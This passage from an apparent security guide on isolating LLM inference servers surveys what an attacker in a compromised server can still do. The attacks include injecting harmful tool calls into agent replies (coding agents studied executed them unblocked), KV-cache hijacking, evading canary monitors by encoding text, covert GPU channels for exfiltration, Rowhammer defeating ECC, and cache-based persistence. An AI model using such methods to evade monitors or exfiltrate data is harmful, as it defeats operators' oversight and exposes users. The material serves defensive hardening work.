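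Senges then tried llama.cpp with Vulkan, a general graphics and computing interface that doesn't need nvidia-uvm. CUDA read prompts 2% to 9.5% faster, but both generated text at about 217 tokens per second. That is a small loss of speed for removing a shared device file, and his final configuration uses Vulkan. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of its Vulkan driver, which makes the driver harder to audit. These speeds are for one model on one card, and vLLM users can't simply make the same switch.

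`AddDevice=nvidia.com/gpu=0` relies on a list that NVIDIA's container toolkit generates. Besides the three files, Senges's list included /dev/nvidia-uvm-tools, which was not among the files he reported CUDA opening. An operator who wants to expose as few files as possible has to edit the list and recheck it whenever the toolkit regenerates it.

Senges measured speed but didn't report any attempt to break out of the container. He concedes that sophisticated attackers could get past the design, because the container shares the host's kernel and every GPU server shares nvidiactl.

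### Needs that reopen the boundary

Larger deployments have needs that this one avoids. The commands in the manuals often meet those needs by removing a form of isolation entirely, although there is usually a more limited change that would also work.

When a model runs on several GPUs, its workers exchange data through shared memory. vLLM's *Using Docker* offers two ways to provide it. `--ipc=host` puts the container in the host's IPC namespace, which covers shared memory and some other channels between processes, so an attacker could reach other programs' shared memory if file permissions allow it. `--shm-size` instead gives the container a larger private area of shared memory. The guide treats the options as equivalent, though its example commands use `--ipc=host`. `--shm-size` is clearly better for isolation, and there is good evidence that it works. Red Hat's *Getting started*, a manual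 for a product built on vLLM, uses a private 4 GB area in its commands, including one for two GPUs, and suggests 8 GB if problems occur.

Traffic between machines is harder to contain. It isn't encrypted or authenticated, so an attacker on one machine running part of a model can attack the others. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* describes how secondary machines in vLLM's older V0 engine unpacked data from the primary with pickle, which let whoever controlled the primary run code on all of them. An operator can sometimes avoid this traffic by choosing a model, or a lower precision, that fits on one machine. Otherwise the server needs a second network interface that leads only to its partner machines, with firewall rules on the host's side. vLLM's `VLLM_HOST_IP` setting should contain that interface's address. Joining the host's network namespace would also work, but it would expose every local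 service on the host to the server.

Some clusters use network cards that read and write GPU memory directly, for speed. This traffic bypasses most of the kernel's network code, so firewall rules on the host don't filter it. Many of these cards can be split into several virtual cards. If the server needs such a card, the operator can give it the device files for one virtual card, on a network that carries no other traffic. Any filtering then has to happen in the card or the switch.

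Downloading weights at startup is one of the easiest requirements to remove. vLLM's standard command passes in a Hugging Face token, requires internet access and mounts the user's whole Hugging Face cache as writable. That cache holds every other model the user has downloaded and often a saved copy of the token. Red Hat recommends downloading the model first and giving vLLM a local path because downloads sometimes hang. The security benefit is larger, since the server then needs no token, internet connection or writable copy of the weights.

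Servers for models that accept images or video often fetch them from addresses in the request. OSV's advisory *GHSA 3f6c 7fw2 ppm4* (2025) describes how attackers can use this to reach internal services and gives vLLM's list of permitted domains as the fix. vLLM also suggests refusing redirects, which can lead from a permitted domain to a forbidden one. Both measures are part of the server's own code, so they stop a malicious client but not an attacker who already controls the server.

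The advisory argues against leaving the problem to the surrounding infrastructure, which can't easily tell the server's legitimate requests from those a malicious user has caused. This objection applies only if the server needs to make outgoing requests. If the gateway downloads the media and sends the data inside the request, the infrastructure can block all outgoing connections. The gateway can also place files in a directory that the server reads. vLLM supports this too, and Hugging Face's *optimize multimodal deployments with vllm* shows a command with such a directory. If the server must fetch media itself, it can use the proxy described in Anthropic's guide, which runs outside the container, connects through a Unix socket and permits only listed domains. An attacker could still send data to any domain on the list.

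Operators often give monitoring programs more access than they need; the methods described here don't require one in the server's PID namespace. A program on the host can see the server's processes and read GPU statistics from the driver. Podman collects the server's log output outside the container. The gateway can request llama.cpp's /health page through the existing socket. This is a better test than the recipe's `HealthCmd`, because a socket file can remain after the server stops responding.

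### What inference servers do by themselves

vLLM and llama.cpp leave isolation to the operator. All the separation in Senges's deployment came from Podman, systemd and the host's settings.

vLLM's official image for NVIDIA GPUs runs as root "for backward compatibility", although it includes an ordinary user that operators can select with `--user 2000:0`. The guide's commands for other manufacturers' GPUs are looser. Those for AMD turn the seccomp filter off and add the capability to debug other processes. Those for Intel use `--privileged`, which grants every capability and access to the host's devices, together with the host's network and IPC namespaces. An attacker in a server started this way would have very little left to break through.

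These options don't seem necessary, at least for AMD. Red Hat's AMD command, for an older vLLM version, starts the server with two device paths and private shared memory. It doesn't disable seccomp or add capabilities, though it does turn off file labels in SELinux, another kernel access-control system. Intel's *Security: network, tokens, and cache mounts* describes its own inference container, which runs as an ordinary user with a single capability that lets it place memory close to the processor that uses it. Operators should probably treat the vLLM commands as a quick way to get started, then remove options until something breaks.

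A few programs do restrict themselves, including llamafile, which packs a model and a server based on llama.cpp into one executable file. According to Mozilla.ai's *Security*, its seccomp filter lets the server answer connections but not open any, and prevents it from writing files or starting programs. An optional setting also limits reading to the directories that hold the weights and a few other necessary files. However, llamafile skips the whole sandbox whenever it loads GPU support, because GPU drivers need device access that none of its rule sets allows.

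Seccomp can still be used with a GPU. Senges's container used a GPU without any instruction to switch off Podman's filter. General container filters allow `ioctl`, the system call that carries requests to the GPU driver, while llamafile's does not. Allowing `ioctl` also lets an attacker send the driver any request.

mistral.rs has a sandbox, but only for Python code that a model writes and asks to run. The server itself stays outside it, and the developers recommend a container or virtual machine for that. Even the Python sandbox has no PID namespace, because mistral.rs sets up the sandbox only after it has created the Python process, which is too late.

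### Kubernetes defaults

The containers in a pod share a network namespace, so they have one address and can reach each other on the loopback interface, according to Kubernetes' *Pods*. They can also communicate through shared memory and any volumes the operator mounts in more than one of them. Each container has its own mount namespace and, by default, its own PID namespace.

The recipe therefore doesn't carry over exactly. If the gateway and the server are in one pod, they can share a socket directory, but the server also gets the gateway's network access. If a helper container in the pod downloads the weights, the server gets that container's network access too. It is safer to put the gateway in a separate pod, download the weights in a separate job, and use a network policy to block the server's outgoing connections. The policy is a firewall rule and works only if the cluster's network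 software enforces it. Kubernetes also mounts an access token for its API into each pod by default. An inference server rarely needs the token, and the operator can disable the mount.

The setting `shareProcessNamespace: true` puts all the pod's containers in one PID namespace. Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod* demonstrates this with an nginx container and a shell container that has the debugging capability. Commands in the shell container list nginx's processes, restart one of them and print nginx's configuration file through the root link in `/proc`.

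Three other settings make a pod share the host's namespaces: `hostNetwork`, `hostPID` and `hostIPC`. BoostSecurity's *k8s-host-namespace* warns that `hostNetwork` exposes services that listen on the host's loopback address and may let a container watch other pods' traffic. Helton found in *Kubernetes Privileged Containers and Namespaces* that `privileged: true` leaves most of the pod's namespaces separate from the host's. But Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* explains that a privileged container gets every capability and loses its seccomp filter, so an attacker can reach much of what the namespaces hide, for example by mounting the host's disk. Administrators can reject all four settings by enforcing the "Baseline" level of Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*.

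An ordinary pod also runs without a seccomp filter unless its configuration specifies one or the administrator has turned on `seccompDefault`, according to Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*. The pod's configuration should therefore set the seccomp profile type to `RuntimeDefault`.

Kubernetes took about 10 years to go from the first proposal for user namespaces to full support. *User Namespaces in Kubernetes are finally GA* (Kubernetes, 2026) announced in April that version 1.36 had made them a stable feature. A pod still gets one only if its configuration sets `hostUsers: false`. Kubernetes then assigns each such pod on a machine a separate range of host user IDs, 65,536 by default, so that root in one pod has no special rights over the host or over another pod's files.

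Large volumes were one of the main obstacles because they made pods slow to start. Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file on a volume before a container with shifted user IDs could use it. The kernel can now translate the IDs when it mounts the volume, without changing anything on disk.

Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* lists the remaining requirements. In practice, the machine needs Linux 6.3 or later and a recent container runtime, such as containerd 2.0 with runc 1.2. Every file system in the pod also has to support the translation. NFS, a common way to share files over a network, doesn't support it, so operators who keep weights there have to copy them to a local disk or do without the user namespace.

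A pod with a user namespace can't join the host's network, PID or IPC namespace. A pod that sets `hostIPC: true` to match vLLM's `--ipc=host` therefore can't have a user namespace. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* (2025) describes an experimental feature, off by default, that relaxes this rule for the host network only. It is intended mainly for the cluster's own control programs.

Kubernetes 1.37 added an option that stops programs stored in writable volumes from running, as Kubernetes (2026) explains in *Hardening Container Storage with Bind Mount Options and EmptyDir Permissions*. The option suits a directory for temporary files or uploaded media, but probably not vLLM's compile cache, because it also stops processes from loading compiled libraries stored there.

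The other change affects the programs that manage pods on each host machine. These normally run as root, and giving a pod its own user namespace doesn't change that. *KubeletInUserNamespace (aka Rootless mode) Graduates to Beta* (Kubernetes, 2026) reports that an option to run them as an ordinary user, experimental since 2021, has reached beta.

### Checks from inside the container

A configuration file is weak evidence of isolation, because some software keeps running after skipping a protection, so it is better to test the running server. llamafile logs a notice when it skips its sandbox, and mistral.rs by default continues with whatever isolation layers the host supports.

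The operator can open a shell in the container with `podman exec` or `kubectl exec` and run the commands below. Where possible, the commands inspect process 1, which is the server in this recipe, because the shell's restrictions might differ from the server's.

| Separation | Command | Result if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Files | `cat /proc/1/mountinfo` | The image, the three volumes, temporary and virtual file systems, and GPU driver files |
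| Read-only weights | `touch /models/test` | "Read-only file system" |
| Processes | `ls -d /proc/[0-9]*` | Only the server, the shell and the command |
| Network | `cat /proc/net/dev` | Only `lo`, the loopback interface |
| User identities | `cat /proc/1/uid_map` | Anything except `0 0 4294967295` |
| Privileges | `cat /proc/1/status` | All `Cap` lines zero, `NoNewPrivs` 1, `Seccomp` 2 |
| Devices | `ls /dev` | Standard files and the chosen GPU's, but no other numbered GPU and no disks |
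| Limits | `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max` | A number, not "max" |
| Inherited access | `ls -l /proc/1/fd` | No host files or unexplained sockets |

A blocked operation does not always show that the isolation is configured correctly. If `touch` returns "Permission denied", the mount is writable and only the file permissions protect the weights. An attempt to connect to the metadata service at 169.254.169.254 should fail at once with "Network is unreachable". If it hangs instead, the container probably has a route out and a firewall is discarding the packets, which is weaker protection and depends on rules elsewhere. The operator should also send a normal request through the gateway, since a crashed server would pass several of these tests.

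In a Kubernetes pod, the network check will show at least one more interface. If process 1 is `/pause`, the pod's containers share a PID namespace, and the operator has to find the server's PID before reading its status.

The kernel always gives the host's first user namespace the number 4026531837 and its first PID namespace the number 4026531836. If `readlink /proc/1/ns/user` or `readlink /proc/1/ns/pid` prints one of these numbers, the server shares that namespace with the host.

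The list of open descriptors needs the most careful review because a server could pass every other check in the table and still hold a socket inherited from the host's network or an open directory inherited from the host's disk.

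## What an attacker can still do inside the namespaces

Suppose an attacker has fully compromised the server set up in the launch recipe, but the server passes every isolation check and the attacker knows of no usable flaw in the kernel or the GPU driver. The attacker still has access to everything the server needs for its job: the weights, the users' requests, the socket to the gateway, the GPU and a few writable directories.

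| Attacker's action | Effect of the three namespaces | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | None for the loaded model; the mount namespace hides other models' files | Controls on egress |
| Read users' prompts and replies, including earlier ones | None | A separate server for each tenant, regular restarts, encryption outside the server |
| Send false replies or harmful tool calls | None | Narrow permissions for agents; reviewers that use a different server |
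| Attack the gateway through malformed replies | None, unless the gateway has namespaces of its own | A simple gateway with limits on the size and duration of replies |
| Crash a shared GPU | None | A GPU of its own, or a hardware partition |
| Read data that other programs left in GPU memory | None | Unaffected or fixed hardware; no sharing |
| Spy on other work on the same card | None | No sharing |
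| Flip bits in GPU memory | None | Cards without known bit flips; error correction together with an IOMMU |
| Use up memory, processor time or disk space | None | Control groups, disk quotas, log limits |
| Leave something that survives a restart | The mount namespace confines it to writable mounts | A read-only or temporary cache |

### Reading weights and conversations

The model's files are the easiest place to copy the weights from, though parts of the model are sometimes in main memory too.

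Copying the model's weights from GPU memory is not much harder for an attacker inside the server. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that vLLM leaves GPU memory to the PyTorch library, which by default reserves large contiguous regions and maps them to contiguous physical pages. Someone who can dump the raw memory can therefore predict where the weights are. CloakLM disguises this layout, which could slow down a thief who reads GPU memory from outside the server but probably does little against code inside it, because that code can use PyTorch to retrieve each part of the model by name. The attacker would still have to get the copy out, for example by hiding it in the server's replies.

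Users' conversations have even less protection from each other. One process handles many users at once and keeps them apart only through its own bookkeeping, which the attacker can rewrite. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on vLLM in *Here is a GIFT*. They used CVE-2025-24357, an older flaw that let them run code in the server, to replace the function that looks up a request's KV cache blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two simulated users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both got a reply that began "Hello, Alice!". The GPU ran only its normal programs during the attack, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar GPU code would have found nothing.

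The attacker can also recover conversations from before the break-in. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) studied llama.cpp and two consumer programs for running models, LM Studio and Ollama. The researchers put a random identifier in each prompt and searched the process's memory for it after the reply was complete. Several readable copies remained, because each processing step makes its own copy and the program doesn't wipe memory after using it. Erasing the copies reduced the residue but didn't eliminate it. The tests covered models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on consumer software. vLLM might behave differently, but its developers would have to deliberately prevent the same problem. Regular restarts limit how far back an attacker can read, since the kernel clears a dead process's memory before another process can use it.

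Some attacks don't require a full compromise. The same researchers found that an authenticated client of llama.cpp could restore another tenant's saved conversation, and it succeeded in all 200 trials. A gateway that forwards only the few paths its users need can block this by leaving out the one for restoring conversations. Filtering paths doesn't stop a second leak they measured. llama.cpp answers faster when it has already processed the same opening text, so a client can time its responses to test whether somebody else recently sent a particular prompt. This worked over a real long-distance connection with a round trip of about 78 milliseconds.

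An operator can try to detect leaks between tenants with canaries, which are unique made-up strings. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests inserting them into one tenant's context and scanning the replies to other tenants for them. The scan would have to run in the gateway, because the attacker controls the server. It should catch accidental mixing like that in the Alice and Bob example, but an attacker who encodes the stolen text first would get past it.

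### False replies and the programs that act on them

An attacker inside the server can change any reply. If the reader is a person, the result is misinformation. Increasingly, though, the reader is an agent, a program that sends requests to a model in a loop and carries out the "tool calls" in the replies, such as commands to run or files to edit. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that the harm from a tampered tool call depends on what the agent's tools can reach. An attacker whose own container has no network can therefore run commands on a developer's laptop that has full internet access, by putting them in the replies that the operator has to let through.

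The closest measurement of this comes from a slightly different setting. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, studied malicious routers, which are intermediaries that forward requests to several model providers. They wrote 400 harmful tool calls and injected each one into recorded replies for three programming tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for each configuration. The injection took four forms:

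- replacing the whole reply with the harmful call
- adding the call to the end of a genuine reply
- adding the call and rewriting the explanation to match
- generating a new reply from a mixture of two sets of word probabilities, one of them steered towards the harmful call

None of the four coding agents tested (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked a single call, even under more restrictive settings. Claude Code's "plan" mode, for example, is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction consists of instructions in the prompt, so the program still executed the injected call. Users would also have had little reason to become suspicious, because in tests of the first method with four models, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

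Fu and colleagues then tried two defences on Claude Code. An allowlist of internet domains and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the harmful calls, depending on the form of injection. A second language model that reviewed each call stopped 39% to 64%. Both defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the calls blocked by the allowlist and 9% to 53% of those blocked by the reviewing models.

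The study assumes an honest provider and a dishonest router. Here, the attacker has compromised the server that computes the replies, and so has at least as much control as the router would. The fourth method would be particularly easy, because the server already computes the word probabilities. The remedy Fu and colleagues favour, that providers guarantee the integrity of their output, is also weaker here. If the compromised server produces the guarantee, or another machine signs whatever the server sends, the guarantee will cover the false reply too.

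A reviewing model should run on a different server from the model it reviews. In the agents' built-in review modes, the review requests passed through the malicious router, which could have tampered with them too. Human approval of each risky step might work better, but the study excluded it. The remaining option is to run the agent in its own sandbox, without credentials it doesn't need, which limits the damage a tool call can do, whoever wrote it.

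This kind of tampering already happens outside laboratories, at least with routers. Fu and colleagues cite a survey of 428 routers, nine of which injected malicious tool calls.

### Malformed replies to the gateway

The gateway has to parse the server's responses, and the attacker can put anything in them. A flaw in the parsing code could let the attacker crash the gateway or run code in it. In Senges's deployment, running code in the gateway would give the attacker more access, because the gateway is nginx, which runs outside the container and has a network connection. Nginx also handles all user logins to the service if the operator has configured logins there.

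The more processing the gateway does on replies, the greater the risk. A gateway that only forwards bytes parses little beyond the HTTP headers. One that counts tokens, filters content or converts between formats also has to parse the body, often with code whose developers assumed the server could be trusted. The gateway should limit the size and duration of replies and treat them as untrusted input, just like requests from unknown clients.

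An attacker can also exploit the shared socket directory. The server can write to this directory, so an attacker can replace the socket with a symbolic link of the same name. nginx would follow the link in its own mount namespace, on the host. If the link pointed to another program's socket and nginx had permission to use it, nginx would pass users' requests to that program. The attacker doesn't control those requests and the gateway permits only a few kinds, so the damage would probably be small. Still, this risk is a good reason to give the gateway its own mount namespace, containing little more than its configuration and the socket directory.

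### Crashing and spying on a shared GPU

If the server has a GPU to itself, an attacker who causes a crash stops only the service they already control. When other programs use the same GPU, the effect of a crash on them depends on how they share it.

By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns, each with its own context (its memory and other GPU state). With Multi-Process Service (MPS), they run at the same time in a shared context, which makes better use of the card. With Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), the hardware splits the card into up to seven partitions.

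*Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces 19 kinds of GPU fault through the hardware and driver. Under MPS, a serious fault in one program can end every other program in the shared context. An attacker can cause such a fault with a few lines of GPU code that tries to access memory outside its bounds. When a model runs on several GPUs, the failure can spread to all of them.

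Liu and colleagues changed the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver so that it redirects bad memory accesses to dummy pages and stops only the program responsible. This worked for all the memory faults that ordinary programs can cause and that spread to other programs. The remaining faults go through NVIDIA's closed firmware, so for those they kept a standby process ready, which restored the service's earlier speed in 355 milliseconds. A standby helps less against an attacker, who can cause the fault again. NVIDIA's own drivers can isolate faults between fixed partitions under MPS from release r610, and MIG isolates them in hardware.

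MIG protects less completely against spying. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested it on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU counts how often it accesses each region of main memory, and after 256 accesses the driver moves that region's data into GPU memory. All partitions share the counters, and containers on the machine share the driver. A program in one partition can tell what the driver is doing for another partition by timing the movement of its own data.

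The researchers used these delays to identify which language model a neighbour was running, with roughly 90% accuracy, and estimated the length of its prompts to within 4.6 tokens on average. They did not recover any text. NVIDIA told them it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share the NVLink connection. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't need a shared connection.

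The paper's other result may matter more for an inference server without a network. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could send each other about 8,500 bits per second through the counters. An attacker who controlled both the isolated server and a neighbour with internet access could use this channel to get data out, and the network namespace would not stop it. At about a kilobyte per second, the channel is fast enough for prompts and credentials, but the 60 GB of weights in the recipe would take about 1.8 years.

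### Data left in GPU memory

In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* showed that some GPUs didn't clear their local memory, a small fast area inside the chip, between programs. Any program with access to an affected GPU could read what the previous program had left in that memory, even from another container. The attack could take fewer than 10 lines of code.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers used the leak to eavesdrop on a chat with a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp. They first collected enough leftover weights to recognise which public model the victim was using. Then they captured the input to the model's last layer, only about 4 KB, and computed the reply from it with their own copy of the weights. The stolen text contained some repeated, missing and wrong words but was easy to follow. To simplify the demonstration, they had replaced llama.cpp's code for one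 operation with a more typical version, so they didn't attack the program exactly as users had it.

The leak affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm stated that their devices were not affected, and Trail of Bits found no leak on the Intel GPU it tested. Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had released fixes for some devices by the time of publication, while AMD was still investigating. The leak is therefore not a current concern for most NVIDIA inference servers, but containers that share another make of GPU may still be exposed if that GPU is affected and has not been fixed.

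### Bit flips

An attacker can also damage a neighbour's data without having access to it. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker reads one row many times in quick succession, which can drain charge from the rows beside it until some bits change. Rowhammer has worked on ordinary main memory for more than a decade.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card. It produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. A few random flips in a model's weights could make it much less accurate, but the attacker couldn't choose what to read or write.

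Its successors removed that limit. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) aimed the flips at the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. By changing an entry in its own table, a program on an A6000 gained access to all the card's memory. *GPUBreach* used this access to read another program's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. It also changed one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of models using the library from as much as 80% to zero. The attack needs only the ability to run ordinary GPU code, which an attacker in an inference server has. It can also lead to root on the host, which would break the perfect isolation assumed here.

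GPUBreach worked only with the card's error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so the card can repair one flipped bit in each small block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, which can reduce the card's speed by up to 10% and its usable memory by 6%.

ECC is no longer enough. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) describes a way to hammer the target rows much harder. With ECC off, this produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with about 16 in *GPUHammer*. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same block. With ECC on, the A6000 hit an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. Three flips can also make the card "correct" the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. *GPUThor* used both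 kinds of error to defeat ECC and gain control of the card's memory.

GPUThor produced no bit flips on the other cards tested, including the A10, L4, L40, A30 and RTX 4090. These cards may resist Rowhammer, or GPUThor's hammering patterns may not work on them.

NVIDIA now advises operators to combine ECC with an IOMMU (the hardware that controls which parts of main memory a device can access), monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU, according to a summary by OSG (2026), an organisation that coordinates shared computing for researchers. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. The researchers planned to release their attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, so attackers may not need to develop their own to target the four affected cards.

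### Exhausting resources

The recipe's control-group limits don't stop an attacker inside the server from occupying all four conversation slots, which leaves no room for real users. Only replacing the server will help.

Disk space is easier to overlook. The cache and socket directories are on the host's disk, and the recipe sets no quota for them, so an attacker could fill the disk and disrupt every other program that writes to it. Podman also collects the server's log output outside the container, so a flood of log messages has a similar effect. If the log has a maximum size, the flood may instead push out older entries, including traces of the break-in. The operator should put a quota on each writable volume, limit the rate of logging and copy the logs to another machine.

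### Surviving a restart

After a restart, the recipe's writable cache of compiled GPU code still contains whatever the attacker wrote there.

The attacker could replace a compiled routine in the cache with an altered one. If the driver loads that routine without checking who wrote it, the next server will run the attacker's version. GPU code can read and change the model's data in GPU memory, so the altered routine could distort replies.

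The consequences are worse for vLLM because its compile cache includes libraries that run on the CPU, inside the server process. An attacker who altered one of these libraries would fully compromise the server again after every restart, even if the operator had fixed the flaw that let them in.

The operator can avoid this by filling the cache in a trusted run, before the server accepts requests, and then mounting it read-only. They would have to repeat this after changing the model, the driver or the server's version, and test that the server starts without write access. Keeping the cache in an in-memory directory is simpler but slows every start, because the server has to recompile the code.

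A shared KV cache could have the same problem. LMCache's cache server keeps running when an inference server restarts. An attacker who stored altered results there for an opening text that many requests share might affect replies from every server that reads those results. The operator should clear this cache too after an intrusion.

GPUThor can leave a fault in the hardware. A card normally retires a faulty row of memory and uses a spare, but it stops doing so after eight uncorrectable errors in the same bank (a section of the chip). Further faults in that bank persist through resets and reboots, and the card reports that it needs replacing. GPUThor reached this state on an A6000 within 18 hours.

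### GIFT: tracking whose data is whose

Most of the measures so far limit damage outside the server. GIFT, a system Shi and colleagues built after their Alice and Bob demonstration, is meant to keep users' data separate even when the attacker runs code in the server.

It relies on a division of labour in programs such as vLLM. The part that runs on the main processor decides which data goes where, but it rarely needs to know what the data says. GIFT therefore gives that part only encrypted data. A small separate program, the monitor, runs in its own virtual machine and has sole control of the GPUs. A request goes through these steps:

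1. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
2. The inference server schedules the request without being able to read it, and asks the monitor to run a GPU program on it.
3. The monitor checks that the program is on its list of approved ones, and that running it wouldn't mix two users' data.
4. If the check succeeds, the monitor decrypts the tokens, sends them to the GPU and records who owns each piece of the result.
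5. When a reply token is ready, the monitor encrypts it with the owner's key and returns it to the server.

Checking every GPU instruction would make the server several times slower, so Shi and colleagues worked out in advance how data flows through each type of GPU program. One rule is that when a program adds two tables of numbers, the matching rows must have the same owner, who also owns the resulting row. The monitor applies these rules on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier work, so the GPU rarely has to wait.

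Adding GIFT to vLLM and to DistServe, another inference server, reduced throughput (tokens processed per second) on NVIDIA A800 GPUs by at most 4.1% and 2.3% respectively. A stricter version adds hardware encryption for users who don't trust the host's operating system either. It reduced throughput by up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check.

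GIFT's protection for prompts and replies should hold after a full compromise, because neither the keys nor the readable data are in the process the attacker controls. If an attacker replaced the KV-cache function again, the monitor would detect that one user's request was using another's blocks and would not run it. Shi and colleagues argue this from the design, and their argument is convincing as long as the monitor, the GPU driver and the virtual machine have no serious flaws. The monitor has about 5,600 lines of code, compared with 3.6 million for vLLM and the software it depends on.

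The design would probably also help protect the GPU, although this was not tested. The inference server no longer needs the GPU's device files, and an attacker who can run only approved GPU programs would find it much harder to crash the card or hammer its memory.

GIFT explicitly excludes denial of service, side channels (indirect leaks such as timing) and false results. For false results, Shi and colleagues assume that users will notice badly wrong replies. An attacker who can't read or encrypt the tokens would struggle to write a particular harmful tool call, so the risk may be smaller than it sounds, but they don't guarantee this.

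Adopting GIFT also takes work. Each inference server needs changes to fewer than 120 lines, but developers have to write the rules for new GPU programs partly by hand. The existing library covers 29 families of these programs. Users need software that encrypts their prompts, and a gateway that filters prompts or replies can no longer read them.

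## Access controls on model weights and data

An access control checks who sent a request before allowing it. The kernel checks a process's user ID before letting the process open a file, and a cloud storage service checks the key sent with a download request. Once an attacker fully compromises the inference server, the attacker's requests carry the server's user ID and keys, so they pass the same checks as the server's requests. GIFT avoids this problem for prompts by never giving the server readable text, but an ordinary inference server has to read the weights it loads.

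Stricter permissions on the weights a server loads don't stop an attacker who controls that server, because a rule that blocked the attacker would also stop the server from loading the model. The operator can only limit what else the server's identity can access. A server that runs one model doesn't need to read the company's other models, its training data or the credentials that fetch weights. If these are files on the host, a mount namespace can hide them. Often they are in network storage, where the mount namespace has no effect and access depends on the storage service's permissions and on whether the server can reach the service.

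### Delivering the weights

How the weights get to the server largely determines what an intruder finds there besides the weights.

| Delivery method | What an intruder in the server gets | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The server holds a storage credential | The running model, and everything else the credential opens | Only what the credential's permissions exclude |
| A separate loader fetches one model, the server mounts it read-only, and the loader exits | The running model | Other models and the credential |
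| A key service releases a decryption key to verified software | The running model, decrypted in memory | Other models, if each has its own key and the service refuses to release those keys to this server |

With the first method, which is the easiest to set up, operators often use one credential for a whole storage bucket. An intruder who obtains it can copy every model in the bucket. If the credential also allows writing, the intruder can replace weights that other servers will load later, which spreads the compromise beyond one container. A credential that can only read one model's files removes both problems. Short expiry times help less, because if the server can renew its credential, an intruder on that server can too.

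An attacker may also copy the credential and use it from another computer after losing access to the server. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic defends against this by rejecting operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved networks, even when the credential is valid. This does not stop an attacker from using the credential on the compromised server itself, because that server's address is approved.

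Intel's guide to its inference container recommends the second method. On Kubernetes, an "init container", which finishes before the serving container starts, can hold the Hugging Face token and download the weights. The serving container never receives the token, and it mounts the downloaded files read-only so it can't rewrite weights that other pods will load. The init container is also a good place to check the files against known checksums.

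Operators can undo this separation by accident. Mounting a personal Hugging Face directory also exposes the token saved there. One symptom, according to Intel's guide, is that a model that requires approval works on one person's machine, where the token is present, and fails everywhere else. If a cloud platform assigns storage permissions to a whole pod, the server also keeps the loader's permissions after the loader exits. Running the loader as a separate job with its own identity avoids this.

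A loader that exits doesn't suit a server that has to switch models while running. Instead, a small program outside the container could keep the credential and mount approved models on request. An intruder could request any model on the approved list, so the list should be short.

### The metadata service

A cloud machine usually has a role, which is a set of permissions for the provider's other services. The metadata service issues temporary credentials for that role.

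Even if an operator mounts one model's directory read-only and sets the file permissions correctly, the machine's role may be able to read the whole storage bucket because the loader needed that access. An attacker in the server can then get the role's keys from the metadata service and download the other models. The host's file permissions don't prevent this, because the storage service receives a valid request from the machine's role, and nothing in the request shows that it came from a container running as user 101000. If the role can also read stored passwords or start new machines, the attacker can do those things too.

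Cloud providers have made the instance metadata service harder to abuse, mainly for attackers who can't run code in the server. The newer version of Amazon's service requires a program to first get a session token with a PUT request. A client who tricks an inference server into fetching an image address normally can't make it send a PUT request, but an attacker running code in the server can send one.

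Amazon's instance metadata service also limits the reply carrying the session token to one network hop by default. A container with its own network namespace behind a veth pair is typically one hop further away, so the reply expires before reaching it. A container that shares the host's network namespace still receives the reply. Operators often raise the limit to two hops so that containers can use the service, but this removes the protection for all of them.

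It is safer to give the server no route to the address, as in the launch recipe, or to block the address with a firewall rule on the host's side if the server needs a network connection. The machine's role should also have as few permissions as possible, in case someone later changes the rule.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption at rest stores files in encrypted form, which protects the weights from someone who steals a disk or copies a storage bucket without the key. The storage system or the inference server decrypts the files when the server opens them, so an attacker who has compromised the server can still read them.

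Confidential computing extends the protection to data in use. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, explains how it could work for AI models. The processor creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory even the host's kernel can't read. The hardware also turns off debugging features in the TEE and can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the TEE started with.

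With these features, a model's owner can deliver weights to a machine that somebody else controls:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and places them in ordinary storage.
2. The TEE starts. It produces an attestation that contains hashes of its software and a temporary public key.
3. The program in the TEE sends the attestation to a key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and the hashes. If it recognises the software, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
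5. The program in the TEE decrypts the key, then the weights.

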